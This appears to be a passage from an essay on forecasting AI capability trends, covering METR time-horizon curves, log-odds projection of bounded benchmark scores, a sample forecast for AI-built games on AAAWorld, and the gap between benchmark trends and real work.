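A year ago, the highest and lowest of these curves differed by a factor of 1.5. METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so one result from that time can't show which curve is right. Older results are of limited use because the growth rate may have changed when reasoning models appeared. Even in six months, it would be very hard to tell steady growth from accelerating growth.

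The ceiling of an S-curve is especially hard to estimate early on. If the first curve had a ceiling of 1,000 hours instead of 100, its value a year ago would have been 2.7 hours instead of 3.5. A difference of about 50 minutes in a year-old measurement would therefore change the estimated ceiling tenfold. METR gives this as a reason not to fit an S-curve to its data, and says it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

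*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results up to November 2025 and put its halfway point in June 2025. The best time horizons were then between one and a half and two hours, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Models passed that ceiling long ago. Part of the mistake came from fitting the curve by minimising errors in hours, which gave the few newest models far more influence than all the earlier ones.

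Ge and colleagues explain a slowdown by treating a model's ability as the product of two parts, the base model and its reasoning, each with its own S-curve. When one part levels off, the other can keep the total growing, so growth looks exponential until the last part levels off too. In this view, growth stays steady only if developers keep making new breakthroughs. Ge and colleagues estimated that reasoning would pass its halfway point in June 2026, and that their forecast and METR's would be close until July. METR's November results don't show the predicted slowdown, but Ge and colleagues had presented it as a plausible alternative and acknowledged that the data couldn't rule out exponential growth.

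The argument for acceleration is that better AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence that this explains the faster progress at Anthropic. If it does, doubling times could keep shrinking.

Such a curve can't continue forever. In the example, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) discusses a model of AI research with the same property. The researchers who proposed the model treat the infinite result as the point where it breaks down, not as a prediction.

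*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that extending a trend can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports what looks like a sudden jump on tasks that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that the 50% horizon on these tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In September, they estimated that GPT-6 Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes.

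That estimate was partly guesswork, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests. The estimated horizon was 150 minutes with the main set of tests, but it fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary tests with much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. METR could have similar trouble checking a forecast of 272 hours. At $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a task of that length would cost $13,600.

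### Scores that stop at 100

Percentages and other scores with a maximum need a different method of projection. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the average player rating (Reference Attainment, or RA) on the Easy tasks in *AAAWorld* rose from 26.9 to 46.6. Adding the same 19.7 points for each new generation would give 66, 86 and then 106, but the scale ends at 100.

One solution is to convert the score to log-odds, ln(P / (100 − P)), which have no maximum. Sol's score becomes −1.00 and Astra's −0.14, a gain of 0.86. Adding 0.86 for each of the next three generations and converting back gives scores of 67, 83 and 92. The first is almost the same as the straight-line projection, but later gains shrink as the score approaches 100.

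Forecasting in log-odds keeps the predicted score within the scale, but players' ratings may not follow the resulting curve. A bounded score is also a poor test of whether ability is growing exponentially, because it must flatten near the top even if the models improve faster.

### A forecast for games

"AI will make good games next year" is too vague to check. A better claim is that by 30 November 2027, a publicly available model will reach an average RA of at least 60 on 40 new *AAAWorld* tasks, under these conditions:

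- The organisers choose the tasks at random from the 866 they have held back, and use the benchmark's usual prompts.
- The model gets one attempt at each game in the OpenCode harness, with no help from a person.
- Each attempt can use up to $50 of computation at public prices.
- At least ten players rate each game without knowing which model made it, and a game that fails to start scores zero.
- Fable 5.2 builds the same 40 games, so that the organisers can tell whether players have become stricter.

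Fable 5.2 has the best average so far on the Challenge tasks in OpenCode, at 48.1. The most similar past cases for estimating how much this could rise are the gains between earlier models on the same benchmark. The table converts each gain to log-odds and applies it to 48.1 three times, on the assumption that a developer will release three comparable upgrades in a year.

| Past upgrade | Change in RA | Gain in log-odds | Result after three such gains |
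|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, Challenge | 41.9 to 45.0 | 0.13 | 58 |
| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, Easy and Medium | 32.6 to 39.8 | 0.31 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, Easy | 26.9 to 46.6 | 0.86 | 93 |

There are good reasons to expect a result near the low end. Part of the Opus gain came from games that had previously failed to start, and the newest models have few such failures left to fix. The jump from Sol to Astra was unusually large. Higher ratings will also depend more on design, which is harder to train for than working code.

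A reasonable central forecast is an RA of 60, with an 80% chance that the result will be between 50 and 75. The claim is therefore about as likely to be true as false. There is about a one in ten chance of reaching 75, which would mean that the average game was close to the commercial game it was modelled on, within a small scene. These probabilities are judgements, because three past upgrades, all from 2026, are too few for any formula to give reliable ones.

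If the RA rises from 48.1 to 60 at a steady rate in log-odds, it would be about 54 after six months, in mid-2027. A test score above 57 or below 51 at that point would be a good reason to revise the forecast, because the 95% interval in earlier tests with 40 tasks was about 3 points either side of the average. The forecast should also go up if a developer trains a model on a large number of players' ratings and the model's working games improve sharply.

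Using METR's tasks as the reference class instead would suggest a tenfold longer time horizon in a year, but nobody knows how many RA points that would add.

### From a small game to a large one

Cotra gives writing a simple browser game as an example of an eight-hour task. A large commercial game can take a team about 1.4 million hours. If the large game is treated as a single task, models would need almost 16 doublings from 27 hours to reach it. That would take nearly five years at 3.6 months per doubling, or about nine years at seven months per doubling.

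But a large project is mostly a collection of smaller jobs. If this were completely true, Cotra argues, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. At the faster rate, the 50% horizon would reach 80 hours in less than six months, and the 80% horizon would do so 9 to 12 months later. At the same measured rate, the wait could therefore be little more than a year or nearly five years, depending on how well the work splits into smaller jobs.

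Cotra doubts that the work splits up so neatly. Dividing a six-month project into parts that people could do without understanding the whole might take two months, and for a large game it would probably take much longer. Even in a small game, the parts affect one another. The rules, for example, may depend on how the game draws its graphics.

Several abilities have to improve for a model to make a large game, and they may improve at different rates:

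- **Length.** The model has to keep working usefully for much longer. METR's horizons are the best evidence of progress here.
- **Consistency.** If each feature works 99% of the time, the chance of a faultless game falls from 82% with 20 features to 13% with 200. To get back to 82%, each feature must work 99.9% of the time. The number of pairs of features that could interfere with each other also rises, from 190 to 19,900.
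- **Original design.** A small game can rely on one good idea, while a long one needs new ideas that keep players interested for many hours. METR's tests suggest that models are much weaker at open-ended judgement than at coding.
- **Testing.** Software can play a level thousands of times to look for faults, but people have to find out whether a 40-hour game becomes boring after 30.

When models can build a game depends on which of the required abilities takes longest to become good enough. Suppose a large game requires models to become eight times better at both length and design, by some suitable measure. If length doubles every 3.6 months and design doubles every year, models will reach the required level in length after about 11 months, but in design only after three years.

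### Planning for fast progress

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to focus more on the slope of the curve than on its latest point. It argues that if the trend continues, it matters little whether the best horizon is 12 or 16 hours. At one doubling every seven months, that difference equals less than three months of progress. Focusing on the slope also helps prevent overreaction to one impressive release, as Cotra seems to have had after Opus 4.6.

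People who use these models should also test them often. For example, newer models changed Simon Willison's mind within weeks about whether AI could design fun games. A simple method is to keep a few private prompts, run each several times on every major release, and save all the results, including the failures. Some of the prompts should be too hard for current models, since easy ones can't show further improvement.

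A team planning for the next generation of models should avoid spending a year on a workaround for a fault that may disappear in three months, but it shouldn't always wait. Suppose a small studio needs 10 weeks to finish a game with today's model, and a model due in 12 weeks would cut the work to 2 weeks. Waiting would take 14 weeks in total, so the studio should start now. If the job took 30 weeks today, it would be better to wait, or to begin with the parts that a new model won't change.

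Mowshowitz extrapolates from METR's report on Anthropic that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year. He calls the extrapolation naive and says the estimates could be wrong or progress could run into bottlenecks.

### When tests and work diverge

Some people have already based major decisions on such trends. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that company heads have radically changed their strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments. It points out that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace.

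Naam argues that forecasters should now rely on records of real work. Benchmarks favour tasks that software can mark as right or wrong, so their trends may not predict progress on messier jobs. In October 2026, agents' 50% horizon in OpenAI's own work was about 2.2 hours and doubling every five months. Continuing that trend for a year gives about 12 hours, compared with 272 from METR's tests. At 80% success, the horizon would grow from 16 minutes to only 25.

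These forecasts are rough, since each rate comes from just two sets of results and OpenAI and METR may count hours differently. Still, these figures deserve more weight than METR's for estimating how much routine research work agents will handle next year.

Lewis (2026) raises a different objection in *General capability*, that no scale of AI ability has steps of equal size. Nguyen and Fithian found that some tenfold increases in METR's horizon are much easier than others. METR's older set had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it can't show whether the step from 27 to 272 hours will be easy or hard.

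Direct tests on a company's own work avoid some of these problems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. A game studio could run a similar test by giving each new model ten jobs its staff recently finished and counting how many results the staff would have accepted.
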